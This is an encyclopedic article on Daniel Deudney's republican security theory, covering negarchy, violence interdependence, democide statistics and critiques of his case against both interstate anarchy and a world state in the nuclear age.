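# Republican security theory and federal-republican alternatives to world government

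## The question the theory answers, and where it comes from

Republican security theory belongs to international relations, the branch of political science that studies dealings between states. It answers the question of which political arrangements keep people safe from violence as weapons grow more destructive. Daniel Deudney, an American political scientist at Johns Hopkins University, named the theory and stated it most fully in *Bounding Power* (2007). He took most of its ideas from earlier writers who lived in republics or helped to design them, from ancient Greece to the founding of the United States.

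In the first chapter of *Bounding Power*, excerpted in a reader's blog notes, *Deudney: Bounding Power* (2008), Deudney asks "what kinds of political arrangements are necessary for security?" Deudney (2024), in *Nuclear One-Worldisms, Planetary Vulnerability and Whole Earth Security*, narrows the question to which arrangements can preserve both security and liberty now that nuclear weapons exist. By security he means freedom from violence to human bodies. In a 2013 interview, Theory Talks' *Theory Talk #60*, he treats this as a primary task of political association but not the only one. The book's title plays on two meanings of "bounding", since the human capacity to destroy grows in leaps and people have to find ways to limit it.

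Two answers were familiar long before Deudney wrote. One is to live with many armed states and let them check each other. Its best-known modern defender is the American political scientist Kenneth Waltz, in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). Waltz argued that because no government stands above states, each must protect itself. When one grows threatening, others arm or join forces against it, and a rough balance results whether or not anyone intended it. Waltz thought this arrangement was unpleasant but better than a world government, which groups would fight to control or escape.

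The other answer is a single sovereign. Thomas Hobbes gave the classic argument in *Leviathan* (1651). He argued that where no common power exists, anyone may attack anyone, and frightened people do best to give up their liberty to a ruler who can protect them all. Hobbes did not apply this argument to relations between states. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) recounts, he thought rivalry between states hurt individuals much less than life without a state, since states at least kept their subjects at work. Others did apply it. In 1713 the Abbé de Saint-Pierre proposed that the princes of Europe leave their own state of nature by contract and submit their quarrels to a permanent congress. After 1945, according to Deudney, nearly all the early thinkers who believed that nuclear weapons required a new world order concluded that it had to be a world state.

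Deudney agrees with Hobbes that armed groups without a common government can become intolerably dangerous to one another, and he thinks nuclear weapons have brought the whole planet to that point. But he does not conclude that someone must rule, because a government strong enough to disarm everyone would itself endanger the people under it. He proposes instead a union whose members restrain one another and keep their common institutions weakly armed as well. No state in such a union would keep nuclear weapons ready for use, and no world authority would collect them. Deudney coined the word "negarchy" for this kind of order because it negates both the absence of government and rule from above.

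### Anarchy, hierarchy, sovereignty, balance

Scholars of international relations use *anarchy* to mean the absence of any government over a set of armed actors, which need not involve disorder. Canada and the United States are in anarchy toward each other because no authority above them could compel either to keep a promise, yet their border is peaceful. *Hierarchy* is order that comes from subordination to a superior power, as in an empire or a centralised state.

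*Sovereignty* connects hierarchy and anarchy. In Hobbes's formulation, it is supreme legal and coercive authority over a particular population and territory. A sovereign state is therefore a hierarchy internally, but several sovereign states together form an anarchy because there is no authority above them. Anyone who thinks sovereignty cannot be divided will see only these two possibilities, and will see any move away from one as a move toward the other.

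Republican writers broke with that assumption. In the notes to his article *The Philadelphian system* (1995), Deudney contrasts them with Hobbes and the French jurist Jean Bodin, who insisted that sovereignty is indivisible and belongs in the ruler or the state apparatus. In the American version of republicanism, the people at large are sovereign and lend portions of their authority to separate bodies, none of which ever holds all of it.

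The *balance of power* usually means a condition in which no state or alliance can overpower the rest, or the policy of maintaining that condition. Republicans apply the same idea within a constitution, where a legislature can refuse money to an executive or a province can keep its own militia. Deudney uses both senses, and much of his argument depends on treating them as versions of one practice.

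### What "republican" means here

In Theory Talks, Deudney defines republics as political associations that rest on popular sovereignty and in which power-holders limit one another, above all in their use of violence, for the benefit of the people generally. Power in a republic is limited, divided and answerable, so the lack of a king is not enough to make a state republican. This sense of "republican" is unrelated to the American party. Simple majority rule does not meet the definition either, because a majority can be as unchecked as a monarch. Deudney is most interested in the compound republic, in which several bodies hold vetoes and a minority can block what threatens it.

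Philosophers are more likely to connect republicanism with Philip Pettit, whose *Republicanism* (1997) revived it as a theory of freedom. Pettit holds that people are free when nobody has the power to interfere in their choices at will, and he calls this freedom as non-domination. A slave whose kindly master never gives an order is still unfree, because the master could give one tomorrow. Employers and husbands can dominate people in this sense, as governments can.

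The two theories share ancestors and the intuition that power to do harm matters even when its holder does not use it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Federalism* (2003) describes Montesquieu, a central figure for Deudney, as understanding liberty in this way, as security against the abuse of power. But Pettit starts from a person's standing among other people, while Deudney starts from people's physical vulnerability to weapons. For Pettit, a boss who can dismiss anyone on a whim clearly dominates the workers, a case that Deudney's theory barely addresses. Deudney also makes the right amount of government depend on geography and military technology, whereas Pettit's definition of freedom depends on neither.

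### From league to world state

Arguments about world order often go wrong because people use "federation" or "world government" to mean different things. It helps to ask who has the final say in any union, whether members may leave, whether the centre can act directly on individuals, and who controls the weapons.

A *league* is an agreement among states for some purpose, usually peace or common defence. Each state keeps its own forces and its own final say. Hobbes thought leagues lawful and "profitable for the time they last", but their weakness is that they may not last. The "pacific federation" that Immanuel Kant recommended in 1795 is close to a league despite its name, since Kant did not want it to acquire anything like the power of a state or to coerce its members.

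A *confederation* has standing common institutions with a weak centre. According to the same encyclopedia's entry on federalism, members can typically leave, the centre exercises only the authority they delegate to it, and they can veto many of its decisions. Those decisions bind member governments but not citizens directly, and the centre often has no revenue of its own. The American states before 1787 formed a confederation, as did the Swiss cantons until 1847. The European Union is partly a confederation but also has several features of a federation.

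In a *federation*, a constitution divides final authority between the member units and a common government, and neither can change the division alone. Citizens elect both levels of government, and each level acts on them directly. Canada, Australia and the present United States are federations.

A *world state* is a single government over all humanity with a legitimate monopoly of the weapons of war. It is often called Weberian, after the sociologist Max Weber, who defined the state by its monopoly of legitimate force. A world state could be federal internally, so a plan described as "federal" may or may not create one. The liberal, democratic and federal world constitution that a committee in Chicago drafted in the 1940s would have created a world state.

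*World government* is the looser term, and it has confused readers of Deudney. Princeton University Press summarises *Bounding Power* as a case for "mutually restraining world government". Deudney says in his Theory Talks interview that humanity must leave interstate anarchy without moving to a world government in the form of a world state. The two statements are consistent only if government can exist without a state, which is the claim he most needs to establish.

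Deudney's favourite example, the early United States, does not fit neatly into the standard list. The Constitution of 1787 created a government that could tax and judge individuals, which by the usual criteria makes it a federation. In *The Philadelphian system*, however, Deudney calls the United States until 1861 a states-union, more than an alliance and less than a single state, because it had no monopoly of legitimate violence. He classifies by who controlled armed force rather than by whom the laws applied to. That is reasonable for a theory about violence, but it means that his "union" and a constitutional lawyer's "federation" can be the same country.

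### Deudney and his works

Deudney came to the subject through policy. According to the Global Governance Forum's profile *Daniel Deudney*, he studied political science and philosophy at Yale, then worked in the late 1970s on energy and the environment for Senator John Durkin of New Hampshire, and later at the Worldwatch Institute, an environmental research group in Washington. At Worldwatch he published *Whole Earth Security* (1983), a first sketch of the later theory. He then did a doctorate at Princeton, where he also worked on nuclear arms control with a group of physicists and others. He told Theory Talks that his years in Washington had convinced him the nuclear problem was rooted in the "statist and realist frames" that people used without thinking. He named the American philosopher John Dewey as a great influence. Dewey had argued in 1927 that industry creates new groups of people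 with a common stake in its effects, and that these groups need new forms of government to match. Much of Deudney's project extends this argument to everyone on the planet.

Deudney introduced negarchy in his 1995 article in *International Organization*, where he presented the early American union as a historical case of it. He suggested that the case might be relevant to the European Union and to the control of nuclear weapons. *Bounding Power* (2007) expanded the argument into a history of Western thinking about security from ancient Greece to the nuclear age.

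In *Dark Skies* (2020), Deudney turned to outer space. He argues that its most consequential use so far has been as a corridor for long-range bombardment, which has made nuclear catastrophe more likely, and that colonies on other worlds would bring severe threats of their own. The book is a reply to enthusiasts who present space as an escape route for humanity or as insurance against disaster on Earth. The 2024 chapter returns to nuclear weapons and describes "nuclear one-worldism", the view that these weapons make a system of separately armed states unviable and require a new world political order. Deudney sets out what nuclear one-worldists think, including his own proposals, and says that he is not trying to prove them right against their rivals.

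### Realism and liberalism as fragments

Deudney's most ambitious historical claim in *Bounding Power* is that realism and liberalism, the two schools that dominate the study of international relations, both inherited pieces of a single older tradition. Its main authors were republicans writing about republics. Realists, Waltz among them, hold that states in anarchy must rely on their own power, and they count Thucydides, Machiavelli and Hobbes as their forebears. Liberals put more weight on trade, international institutions and the tendency of democracies to keep peace with one another, and they look back to Kant.

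On his account, both schools lost part of the theory they inherited. Older writers on anarchy assumed, often without saying so, that its danger depends on how easily people can reach and kill each other. Realists still study anarchy but leave out this variable. Liberals study how states depend on one another, but mostly in trade and other peaceful dealings. As he told Theory Talks, realists discuss violence and liberals discuss interdependence, but hardly anyone discusses interdependence in violence. Both schools also have trouble accounting for a government that consists of mutual restraints, because realists define government as hierarchical and liberals have largely stopped theorising about political structure.

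Deudney makes two claims. The first is about intellectual ancestry, and Hobbes fits it poorly because he defended absolute rule and denied that a mixed state was possible. Deudney can use Hobbes's analysis of anarchy, but he has to discard the remedy that Hobbes thought followed from it. The second claim is that current theories leave out a variable and a type of order. This could be true even if historians rejected the entire ancestry, and it is the claim that Deudney's proposals for nuclear weapons depend on.

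Reviewers praised the book. It shared the 2008 Jervis-Schroeder prize of the American Political Science Association's section on international history and politics, and the International Studies Association's Book of the Decade award in 2010. Princeton University Press quotes John Ikenberry, who called it "truly brilliant" in *Foreign Affairs*, and Charles Kupchan, who ranked it among the most important recent books on international relations theory. The prizes are better evidence of its standing than these quotations, because publishers choose which quotations to print and Ikenberry often writes with Deudney.

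The Japanese political scientist Takashi Inoguchi (2008), reviewing *Bounding Power* for *Ethics & International Affairs*, called it a masterly contribution but raised two objections. The first is that Deudney builds his tradition almost wholly from Western sources, although comparable ideas appear in the histories of many other countries. The Haudenosaunee, or Iroquois, are good evidence for this. They joined five nations, and later six, under an oral constitution that some scholars date to the twelfth century. Their Grand Council dealt with war, peace and treaties but could not interfere in a member nation's internal affairs. Examples like this count against the idea of one main tradition, but they do not weaken the structural argument and may even support it, since people with no Greek or Roman books arrived at a similar arrangement.

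Inoguchi's second, deeper objection is that Deudney does not explain how the world would get from armed states to a union, and that the transition might itself require the bloodshed and domination the theory exists to prevent. Who would persuade the nuclear powers to give up their weapons, and would the United States have to force the pace? Deudney's later answer, in the 2024 chapter, is a series of successively deeper arms control steps, with no founding moment at which anyone takes charge. This avoids a conqueror, but each nuclear state must still agree to each step. Deudney told Theory Talks that leaving anarchy on a global scale would be essentially unprecedented, and that even the best inherited theory offers little guidance on it.

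## Why both anarchy and hierarchy threaten survival

Deudney's case for a union without a ruler rests on a short argument about violence:

1. People are secure when they are free from violent death and from subjection to those who could inflict it.
2. Violent power that nothing restrains makes people insecure.
3. Nothing restrains violent power where armed groups can easily reach one another and no government stands over them.
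4. Nothing restrains it where a government is too strong for its subjects to resist.
5. Security therefore requires people to avoid both conditions at once.

Deudney calls anarchy and hierarchy, usually thought of as opposites, "fundamentally alike" because in both, someone can kill at will and the victims cannot stop it.

The restraints in premise 2 need not be laws. As Inoguchi explains in his review of *Bounding Power*, a geographical barrier or a lack of advanced weapons can also act as a restraint, and people have to build restraints where there are no natural ones. Distance limited even Stalin's police, whom no court could stop. Anderton and Brauer (2019), in *Mass Atrocities and their Prevention*, describe a study by the political scientist Yuri Zhukov, who compared about 2.65 million Soviet arrest records with railway maps. The further people lived from a station and from a labour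 camp, the more likely the authorities were to jail them or take their property instead of deporting them.

### Death by government

Readers who think of the state as their protector may find Premise 4 the hardest to believe. The main evidence for it comes from the American political scientist R. J. Rummel, who used the word "democide" for the intentional killing of unarmed people by a government. The term covers genocide, political murder, deliberate famine, deaths in labour camps and the indiscriminate bombing of cities, but not soldiers' deaths in battle. *20th Century Democide*, the opening chapter of Rummel's book *Death by Government* (1994), puts the total at almost 170 million people between 1900 and 1987. By his count, about 38.5 million people died in battle over the same period, roughly 34 million of them in international wars. Fifteen regimes that each killed a million people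 or more accounted for 151 million of the democide deaths, and democracies accounted for about 1 percent of the total.

Rummel's 170 million includes foreigners, though the figure is often taken to cover only people killed by their own governments. He estimated that Nazi Germany killed nearly 21 million people, most of them in countries it had invaded. Anarchy between states contributed as much to the deaths in those countries as tyranny within one state, so comparing the 170 million with battle deaths makes war look less deadly than it was. CISSM's *Deaths in Wars and Conflicts in the 20th Century*, from the University of Maryland, puts the combined total at about 231 million people who died in wars or through the decisions of governments.

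Rummel's total also depends heavily on which deaths he judged intentional. On a later web page, also titled *20th Century Democide*, he raised the total to 262 million. He added 38 million deaths from the Chinese famine of 1958 to 1962, which he had previously excluded, and 50 million deaths under colonial rule.

Other scholars think Rummel's figures are too high. Barbara Harff (2017), in *The Comparative Analysis of Mass Atrocities and Genocide*, respects the scale of his work but repeats her earlier criticism that he almost always leaned towards the highest guesses. Dulić (2004), in *Tito's Slaughterhouse*, traced many of the estimates for communist Yugoslavia to hearsay and highly biased authors. Rummel had assumed that overestimates and underestimates would roughly cancel out, but Dulić compared the results with demographic research and found that they had not, which left the Yugoslav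 figure much too high. He warned that Rummel's totals for other countries could have the same fault if they relied on similar sources.

A more cautious count still supports premise 4. Anderton and Brauer count about 100 million deaths since 1900, including only recorded episodes in which at least 1,000 unarmed people died. That total is more than two and a half times Rummel's figure for battle deaths, and states committed nearly all of the killing. The gap between deaths in such episodes and battle deaths has narrowed in recent decades. Between 1989 and 2017, governments killed about 1.9 million people in such episodes and non-state armed groups killed about 250,000. For almost the same years, Anderton and Brauer (2020), in *Appendix A to Mass Atrocities and Their Prevention*, cite 1.4 million battle deaths.

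Harff also criticizes Rummel's account of causes. Rummel wrote that "absolute Power kills absolutely", but many absolute rulers do not massacre anyone. She gives Saudi Arabia and Uzbekistan as examples of harsh regimes that execute people in the hundreds. Sri Lanka's elected government, by contrast, sent out squads that killed between 13,000 and 30,000 members and suspected supporters of a rebel party in 1989 and 1990. In Harff's view, a regime's power permits mass killing, but the causes lie elsewhere, for example in an ideology that marks some people for removal or in rule by an ethnic minority. This criticism damages Rummel's thesis more than Deudney's, because Premise 4 concerns the constraints on rulers and can be true even if most rulers never want to kill on a large scale.

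### A weak state and a strong one

The Central African Republic shows what happens when a state is too weak. In March 2013 the rebel coalition Séléka seized the capital and the president fled. The new leader dissolved the coalition within months but could not disarm its fighters, who went on looting and killing. The anti-balaka, mostly Christian militias, then took revenge on Muslims in general, not just on the fighters, and the country had no army or police able to protect either side. A United Nations inquiry estimated that 3,000 to 6,000 people had been killed by late 2014 and considered this an undercount.

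Cambodia had the opposite problem between 1975 and 1979. The Khmer Rouge, a communist movement, emptied the cities, put the population to work in the fields and controlled who ate and who could travel. Rummel calculated that they killed over 31 percent of the population in less than four years. Harff found estimates from 1.9 to 3 million deaths in a country of about 7 million, and lowered her own after reading a CIA study that suggested 1.2 to 1.3 million. The lowest figure, 1.2 million, is about one Cambodian in six.

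Cambodia's government was far deadlier than the Central African militias, but other pairs of countries would give the opposite result. In eastern Congo, where armed groups have fought since the 1990s, millions of people may have died from hunger and disease, while an obedient subject of the Saudi monarchy can expect to live. The two cases do show the importance of escape. Many Central African Muslims fled to Chad and Cameroon, and foreign troops came to protect some of those who stayed. Cambodians could rarely get out, and the killing stopped only when Vietnam invaded and overthrew the regime. People under a world state would have no other country to flee to, and no foreign army could invade to overthrow it. Craig's *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma* (2019) includes this point in its summary of Deudney's objection to a world state, although Craig himself favours one.

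### How each danger feeds the other

Cambodia's tyranny grew out of one war and led to another. The Khmer Rouge won power in a civil war that American bombing and Vietnamese troops had widened, and then raided Vietnamese villages until Vietnam struck back.

In a 1906 lecture on armies and the state, the German historian Otto Hintze described how foreign threats produce strong rulers. He compared Prussia, which had open land borders and powerful neighbours, with England, which was protected by the sea. Prussia's rulers kept a large standing army, built a bureaucracy to tax people for it, and pushed aside the assemblies that once had a say over taxes. England could rely mainly on its navy. Since warships are little use for controlling people inland, its kings never gained the same hold over the country, and its parliament survived.

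Harold Lasswell, an American political scientist, applied this idea to the age of air power in his article *The Garrison State* (1941). He imagined a society in which specialists in violence, such as soldiers and police, had become the most powerful group. Because bombers would endanger civilians as much as troops, rulers would have a reason to organise everyone for defence. They would make work compulsory, keep secrets, manage opinion through propaganda and reduce elections to a ceremony. Lasswell offered this as a possibility to guard against, not a firm prediction. Deudney sees a similar danger in nuclear weapons, because the decision to use them can rest with one leader.

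The United States armed itself for more than forty years of Cold War without losing its elections, courts or private economy. Aaron Friedberg's *In the Shadow of the Garrison State* (2000) credits this to Americans' deep suspicion of central power, which limited how far the government could tax, conscript and plan. But a people can also lose its freedom by refusing to centralise. Poland's nobles kept their king weak and their army small, and by 1795 Russia, Prussia and Austria had divided the whole country among themselves.

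War also only partly explains why governments kill. Rummel thought that most democide happens under cover of war or revolution, or in the aftermath. Anderton and Brauer looked at 138 mass killings by states and found that a fifth did not overlap with any war. Of the rest, about a third began before the war, a third in the same year, and only 30 percent later.

Despotic states also endanger other countries. A ruler who can tax and conscript without consent can start a war without asking the people who will fight and fund it. Rummel found no war between stable democracies since 1816 and argued that the less democratic two states are, the more likely they are to fight. But his records also show that democracies killed many foreigners, in colonial wars in the Philippines and Algeria, in the British blockade of Germany and in the bombing of German and Japanese cities. He blamed secrecy, noting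 that the British government misled the House of Commons about its bombing. Another explanation is that the victims had no vote or veto in the governments that killed them. If that is right, checks inside each state mostly protect its own citizens, and people abroad need separate restraints on its power. Deudney's proposed union of states would provide them.

### Hobbes's defence of the sovereign

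Like Deudney, Hobbes put survival first. He finished *Leviathan* just as the English civil wars were ending, and he thought the worst any government could do was hardly noticeable compared with the miseries of civil war. He gave two main reasons for trusting a sovereign with unlimited power. First, a ruler benefits from keeping subjects strong and prosperous, because weak and poor ones cannot defend him. Second, anyone who wants to limit a sovereign needs a greater power to do it, and that power then becomes the real sovereign.

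Twentieth-century history weakens the first reason. Stalin and Pol Pot, the leader of the Khmer Rouge, killed huge numbers of people whose labour and military service they needed. Harff attributes the largest death tolls to attempts to remake society according to an ideology, and a ruler with such a plan may not care that it weakens the country. John Locke objected in 1689 that a person at the mercy of one man who commands 100,000 others is worse off than a person at the mercy of 100,000 separate individuals. People can often fight or avoid separate attackers, but they have little chance against an army under one command.

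Hobbes is still right about many actual choices. Someone who had to pick between an ordinary dictatorship and an ordinary civil war might sensibly pick the dictatorship. But he defends every sovereign, including the worst, and Cambodia is enough to refute a defence that broad. His second reason is harder to answer. If it is sound, people can only choose between anarchy and a master. To refute it, Deudney has to show that several powers can limit one another without any of them ruling the others.

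### The realist reply

Waltz, like Deudney, thought governments can be as deadly as anarchy, but he used the point to defend anarchy among states. In *Theory of International Politics* he observed that the most destructive wars of the century after Napoleon took place inside states, such as the Taiping Rebellion in China, which may have killed 20 million people. He also cited the victims of Stalin and Hitler, and concluded that having a government does not reliably make people safer than having none. Waltz therefore accepts premise 4 of the argument above and rejects premise 3. Craig recounts that Waltz later went further and held that fear of nuclear retaliation would keep a world of nuclear-armed states at peace.

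Deudney can accept Waltz's account of history because Premise 3 applies only to anarchy among groups that can readily destroy one another. For most of the past, distance and weak weapons kept many states from being able to do so. Deudney thinks nuclear weapons have since removed that protection. Past death tolls cannot settle this disagreement, because no war has involved an exchange of nuclear weapons.

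### Are security and liberty the same thing?

Premise 1 joins survival to freedom from subjection, but a person can have one without the other. A prisoner in a well-run jail may be safer from murder than a free person in a violent city. A despot who leaves obedient subjects alone can provide security if it means only staying alive. If security also means freedom from anyone's unchecked power, premise 4 is true by definition, because no despot can provide that freedom, and the death tolls add no support for it.

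Deudney mostly uses the narrower meaning and calls his position "normative survivalism". The argument avoids circularity if liberty is a means to survival. Courts, a free press and rival centres of power give people ways to stop a government before it kills on a large scale. Rummel suggested that people in a free society belong to many groups with competing interests, so leaders struggle to unite them behind a plan for mass murder, and officials who dislike the plan can leak it to reporters. Harff tested part of the idea statistically and found that when a state fails and other risk factors are present, genocide or political mass killing is three and a half times more likely under an autocracy than under a democracy.

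Because survivalism treats liberty as a means to survival, it would support a world state, however unfree its subjects, if that state could be shown to leave people less likely to die violently than any union would. Deudney therefore has to argue that a world state would be deadly as well as oppressive. People who value liberty for its own sake can object to a world state without estimating how many people it would kill, but they then have to say how much extra risk of war they would accept to keep that liberty.

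## How weapons and distance decide when anarchy becomes intolerable

Deudney uses the concept of *violence interdependence* to explain where anarchy threatens survival and where people can live with it. Violence interdependence is the degree to which actors can do each other serious violent harm, given their weapons and the distance between them, and it can rise and fall over time. In Theory Talks he distinguishes four degrees: absent, weak, strong and intense. It was absent between the Aztecs and Ming China, because neither could have sent a single soldier to the other, and intense between the United States and the Soviet Union in the 1960s.

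This differs from economic interdependence, which concerns what each side would lose if trade stopped. Britain and Germany were major trading partners in 1913 and at war a year later. The United States and the Soviet Union traded little during the Cold War, yet each could have destroyed the other.

It also differs from the distribution of power, which Waltz stressed. He compared international systems mainly by their number of great powers, which does not measure what those powers can do to each other. Rome and Parthia were rivals of roughly similar strength, as the superpowers were, but neither could have killed most of the other's people in an afternoon. In *Structural Realism after the Cold War*, Waltz (2000) held that changes in weaponry do not reduce realism's power to explain what states do. But an article on E-IR points out that his followers cannot easily explain the long absence of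 war between great powers without mentioning nuclear weapons, which their theory treats as a feature of individual states and not of the system.

The *offence-defence balance* is closer to Deudney's idea. The American political scientist Robert Jervis wrote in 1978 that offence has the advantage when it is easier to destroy another state's army and take its land than to defend one's own. He thought that nuclear forces able to survive a first strike work much like a strong defence, since nobody can gain by attacking. Deudney asks instead how badly people can be hurt, whether or not anyone wins, and by that measure the same forces are the most dangerous ever built.

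### First and second anarchy

In the opening chapter of *Bounding Power*, Deudney defines a *first anarchy* as "situations of intense violence interdependence combined with anarchy". He holds that nobody can be secure in one, so its members need some form of government over them all. In a *second anarchy*, violence interdependence is weak or strong but not intense. Wars happen and life can be "nasty and brutish", but he considers it tolerable.

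Deudney distinguishes first from second anarchy by whether it is endurable, whoever its members are. Readers can easily take the terms to mean anarchy among individuals and anarchy among states, because early modern writers began with individuals in a state of nature, where even a weak person can kill a strong one in their sleep, and then turned to states, which were harder to kill. Reilly (2020), in *The Long View*, a review that first appeared in 2007, uses the terms this way and warns that nuclear weapons threaten to make the second anarchy "unendurable again". By Deudney's definition, it would then have become a first anarchy. On Reilly's usage, first anarchy is a problem that people solved by founding states, whereas Deudney thinks it has returned on a larger scale, among states.

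### From weapons to institutions

Deudney calls the general thesis *historical security materialism* and set it out in his 2000 article *Geopolitics as Theory*. Geography and technology determine how much harm actors can do to each other and how fast. Oceans reduce both, while better ships and guns increase them. The reach of that harm determines how large an area needs a common system of restraint. A political unit that covers less than that area fails to protect its people from unrestrained neighbours.

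The kind of arrangement matters as well as its size. In Theory Talks, Deudney describes two "modes of protection", or recurring ways of providing security. In the *real-state* mode, a government gathers weapons and soldiers under one command and readies them to fight. In the *republican federal* mode, members of a union deliberately keep their capacity for violence dispersed, unready and slow. Deudney thinks the real-state mode works only where destructive power is scarce and moves slowly, whereas realists recommend it everywhere.

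His reason is the time available to respond. When an invading army needs weeks to arrive, the defender can call up troops, find allies or negotiate, and a false alarm does little damage because there is time to correct it. When an attack takes only minutes, each side has to keep its forces ready to fire at once, and a false alarm can start a war. Preparations that made people safer when attacks were slow therefore endanger them at this speed.

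### The periods

Deudney follows this pattern through four periods. In the ancient world, armies walked and city walls usually kept them out. When Athens asked Sparta for help against the Persians in 490 BC, the Spartans marched about 220 kilometres in three days and still missed the battle of Marathon. A city with its surrounding farmland could be a viable republic, especially on an island or in a mountain valley. As Reilly summarises the book, republics that tried to grow needed strong executives, who became monarchs and then despots.

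From about 1500, cannon could break Europe's old walls. Security required a territory large enough to pay for modern fortresses and a standing army, so the viable unit became a state the size of France or Prussia. The balance of power among such states kept anarchy tolerable. Sea power kept Venice, the Netherlands and England freer than most states.

Railways, steamships and later aircraft made European states too small in their turn. By the world wars, each could do enormous damage to the others within weeks, and continent-sized countries such as the United States and Russia had the advantage. H. G. Wells, whose *Anticipations* (1901) influenced Deudney, expected mechanical transport to merge existing countries into much larger ones. Imperialist writers of the time wanted a few conquering powers to do the merging. Deudney studied this 1890–1945 debate in his doctoral dissertation and sided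 with Wells and Dewey. In *Bounding Power*, he treats Woodrow Wilson's programme for the League of Nations as the republican answer to the same change.

The fourth period began with nuclear weapons and long-range missiles. Deudney describes a "collapse of distance" that has made the whole Earth a single area of mutual vulnerability. Common restraint is now needed across the entire planet, and there is no larger unit to expand into.

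### The same distance at four speeds

Berlin and Moscow are about 1,600 kilometres apart in a straight line. The times below assume typical speeds and no obstructions.

| Means | Average speed | Time for 1,600 km | What it could destroy on arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army on foot | 25 km a day | 64 days | A city, after a siege of weeks or months |
| Troop train | 30 km an hour | 53 hours | Nothing by itself, but it brings an army with heavy guns |
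| B-29 bomber, 1945 | 350 km an hour | About 4½ hours | A few city blocks with 9 tonnes of ordinary bombs, or most of a city with one atomic bomb |
| Ballistic missile | 8,700 km an hour | About 11 minutes | The centre of a large city and many of its suburbs, with a 300-kiloton warhead |

The railway figure overstates how fast an army could move by rail. A German army corps of 1914 filled about 140 trains, so if one left every half hour, the last would start almost three days after the first. Trains also stop at the enemy's border, and the army has to walk from there.

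Slow armies could still destroy cities. Imperial troops killed about 20,000 people at Magdeburg in 1631, but only after a long siege. In March 1945, nearly 300 American bombers killed at least 80,000 people in Tokyo in one night. Five months later, a single aircraft did comparable damage at Hiroshima. The first atomic bomb killed an estimated 75,000 people there, according to military historian Martin van Creveld's essay *The Fate of the State*.

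Deudney writes that transport speeds rose by "some four orders of magnitude" from railways to ballistic missiles in the first half of the twentieth century. That factor of ten thousand is much too high. A fast express around 1900 reached about 100 kilometres an hour, and an intercontinental missile reaches about 25,000, which is 250 times as fast. Even compared with the slow troop train in the table, the missile is only about 800 times as fast. The dates are also wrong, since the first intercontinental missile flew in 1957. The fastest missile of the half-century Deudney names, the German V-2, was less than 60 times as fast as the express.

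Four orders of magnitude does fit two other comparisons. An army on foot averages about one kilometre an hour over day and night, so the missile in the table is more than 8,000 times as fast. The explosive power that one vehicle can carry grew even more, from the B-29's 9 tonnes of ordinary bombs to the equivalent of 300,000 tonnes of TNT. The mistake doesn't undermine Deudney's argument, because the argument depends on warning time. He is right that a missile can reach any place from any other in under an hour, since a flight halfway around the world takes about 45 minutes.

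### Marx and Herz

Deudney modeled his thesis on Karl Marx's theory of history. Marx held that the tools and skills people use to produce things shape who owns what, and that law and politics largely follow from ownership. He argued that revolution follows when new methods of production no longer fit the old forms of ownership. Deudney replaces production with destruction, and modes of production with modes of protection.

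Deudney's copy of Marx's theory lacks an important part, a group that gains from change and fights for it. For Marx, this was the rising class. Without an equivalent, a bad fit between weapons and institutions leaves people in danger but doesn't create anyone with both the power and the motive to fix it. A second objection comes from Marx's collaborator Friedrich Engels, who argued in *Anti-Dühring* (1878) that force depends on weapons and weapons depend on industry. If he was right, destructive technology is a product of the economy and cannot be the starting point of an explanation. Deudney partly concedes this in the 2024 chapter, which says that modern states pay large organisations to invent weapons and that the Cold War rivalry produced many of them, so politics shapes the technology that his theory uses to explain it.

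John Herz, a German Jewish exile who became a leading realist in the United States, came closer to Deudney's thesis half a century earlier. Herz (1957), in *Rise and Demise of the Territorial State*, asked what had made the state the "basic protective unit" and whether it still was. He argued that a state could protect people because it had a hard shell, a defended border that enemies could not easily get through. Gunpowder had ruined the smaller shells of castles and walled towns, and the poet Ariosto cursed the gun as a device "to ruin all the race of human kind". Herz saw the same despair in his own time, when bombers and nuclear missiles could pass over the state's shell. Benjamin Franklin had anticipated this in 1783. After watching a balloon rise over Paris, he asked what prince could afford enough troops to guard his whole country against ten thousand men descending from the clouds.

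Herz and Waltz were both realists, but according to *John H. Herz* (Stirk 2005), Waltz thought a world with two great powers was more predictable, while Herz thought it was more uncertain. In *The territorial trap*, the geographer John Agnew calls Herz's article the "locus classicus" on whether the territorial state is obsolete, but complains that the debate has mostly concerned only whether such states are present or absent. Deudney's four degrees improve on this because they allow for a state that protects its people well against some dangers and badly against others.

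In *The Territorial State Revisited*, Herz (1968) took back some of his earlier ideas. States were plainly not dying, since United Nations membership had grown from 51 in 1945 to 126 by 1968. This is evidence against the prediction that states will disappear once they stop providing protection. Deudney needs only the narrower claim that states no longer provide protection, which the growth in membership does not contradict.

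### Is the theory deterministic?

Critics have long distrusted attempts to explain politics by geography. According to an article on E-IR, the realist Hans Morgenthau held that politics is a field of its own and objected to attempts to make foreign policy a science based on geography. Reilly offers counterexamples. East Asia had many islands and isolated valleys but nothing like the republics of Greece. The Andes are as broken up as Greece, yet by the sixteenth century they held one of the most centralised empires in history. India's terrain favours a single empire more than China's does, he argues, but India's history looks more like Europe's.

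Deudney replies in Theory Talks that his arguments are practical and "not centered on explaining what has or what will happen". He takes the human need for security as fixed and the material world as changing, and asks which arrangements would meet that need under given conditions. People can fail to adopt those arrangements, depending partly on their ideas and identities. He also thinks that scholars who play down material facts end up relying on them. His example is Alexander Wendt's *Social Theory of International Politics* (1999), which explains world politics mainly through shared ideas but brings nuclear weapons into the argument at a crucial point.

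This reply answers most of Reilly's cases. An island without a republic shows only that geography does not produce republics by itself. The Inca governed their mountainous Andean empire with a vast road network and relays of runners, so technology had reduced the effective distance. But a defender of the theory could explain away almost any counterexample in a similar way, and a theory that can be made to fit every case explains little. Deudney's history also becomes weaker evidence for his conclusions. To support a practical claim, he has to show that people in badly fitting units were in fact less safe.

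Some history does support him. The rich city-states of Italy were too small for the age of cannon, and after 1494 French and Spanish armies fought over the peninsula for more than sixty years. But a tiny state can sometimes be safe because nobody finds it worth attacking. Herz notes that the League of Nations rejected Liechtenstein's application because it could not defend itself. Liechtenstein then got through the Second World War without being invaded, while Poland and France, which had some of the largest armies in Europe, were overrun.

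### Needing an arrangement and getting it

Inoguchi's review of *Bounding Power* raised the possibility that the whole planet will never get common restraint, even if it now needs it. Earlier periods offer little reassurance. The sociologist Charles Tilly counted about 500 more or less independent political units in Europe in 1500 and about 25 in 1900. Europe arrived at larger units partly because many small ones lost wars or were absorbed by stronger neighbours, and the survivors could copy what worked. But if the whole planet's arrangements fail in a nuclear war, there may be no better-organised rival to take over and nobody left to learn from the mistake.

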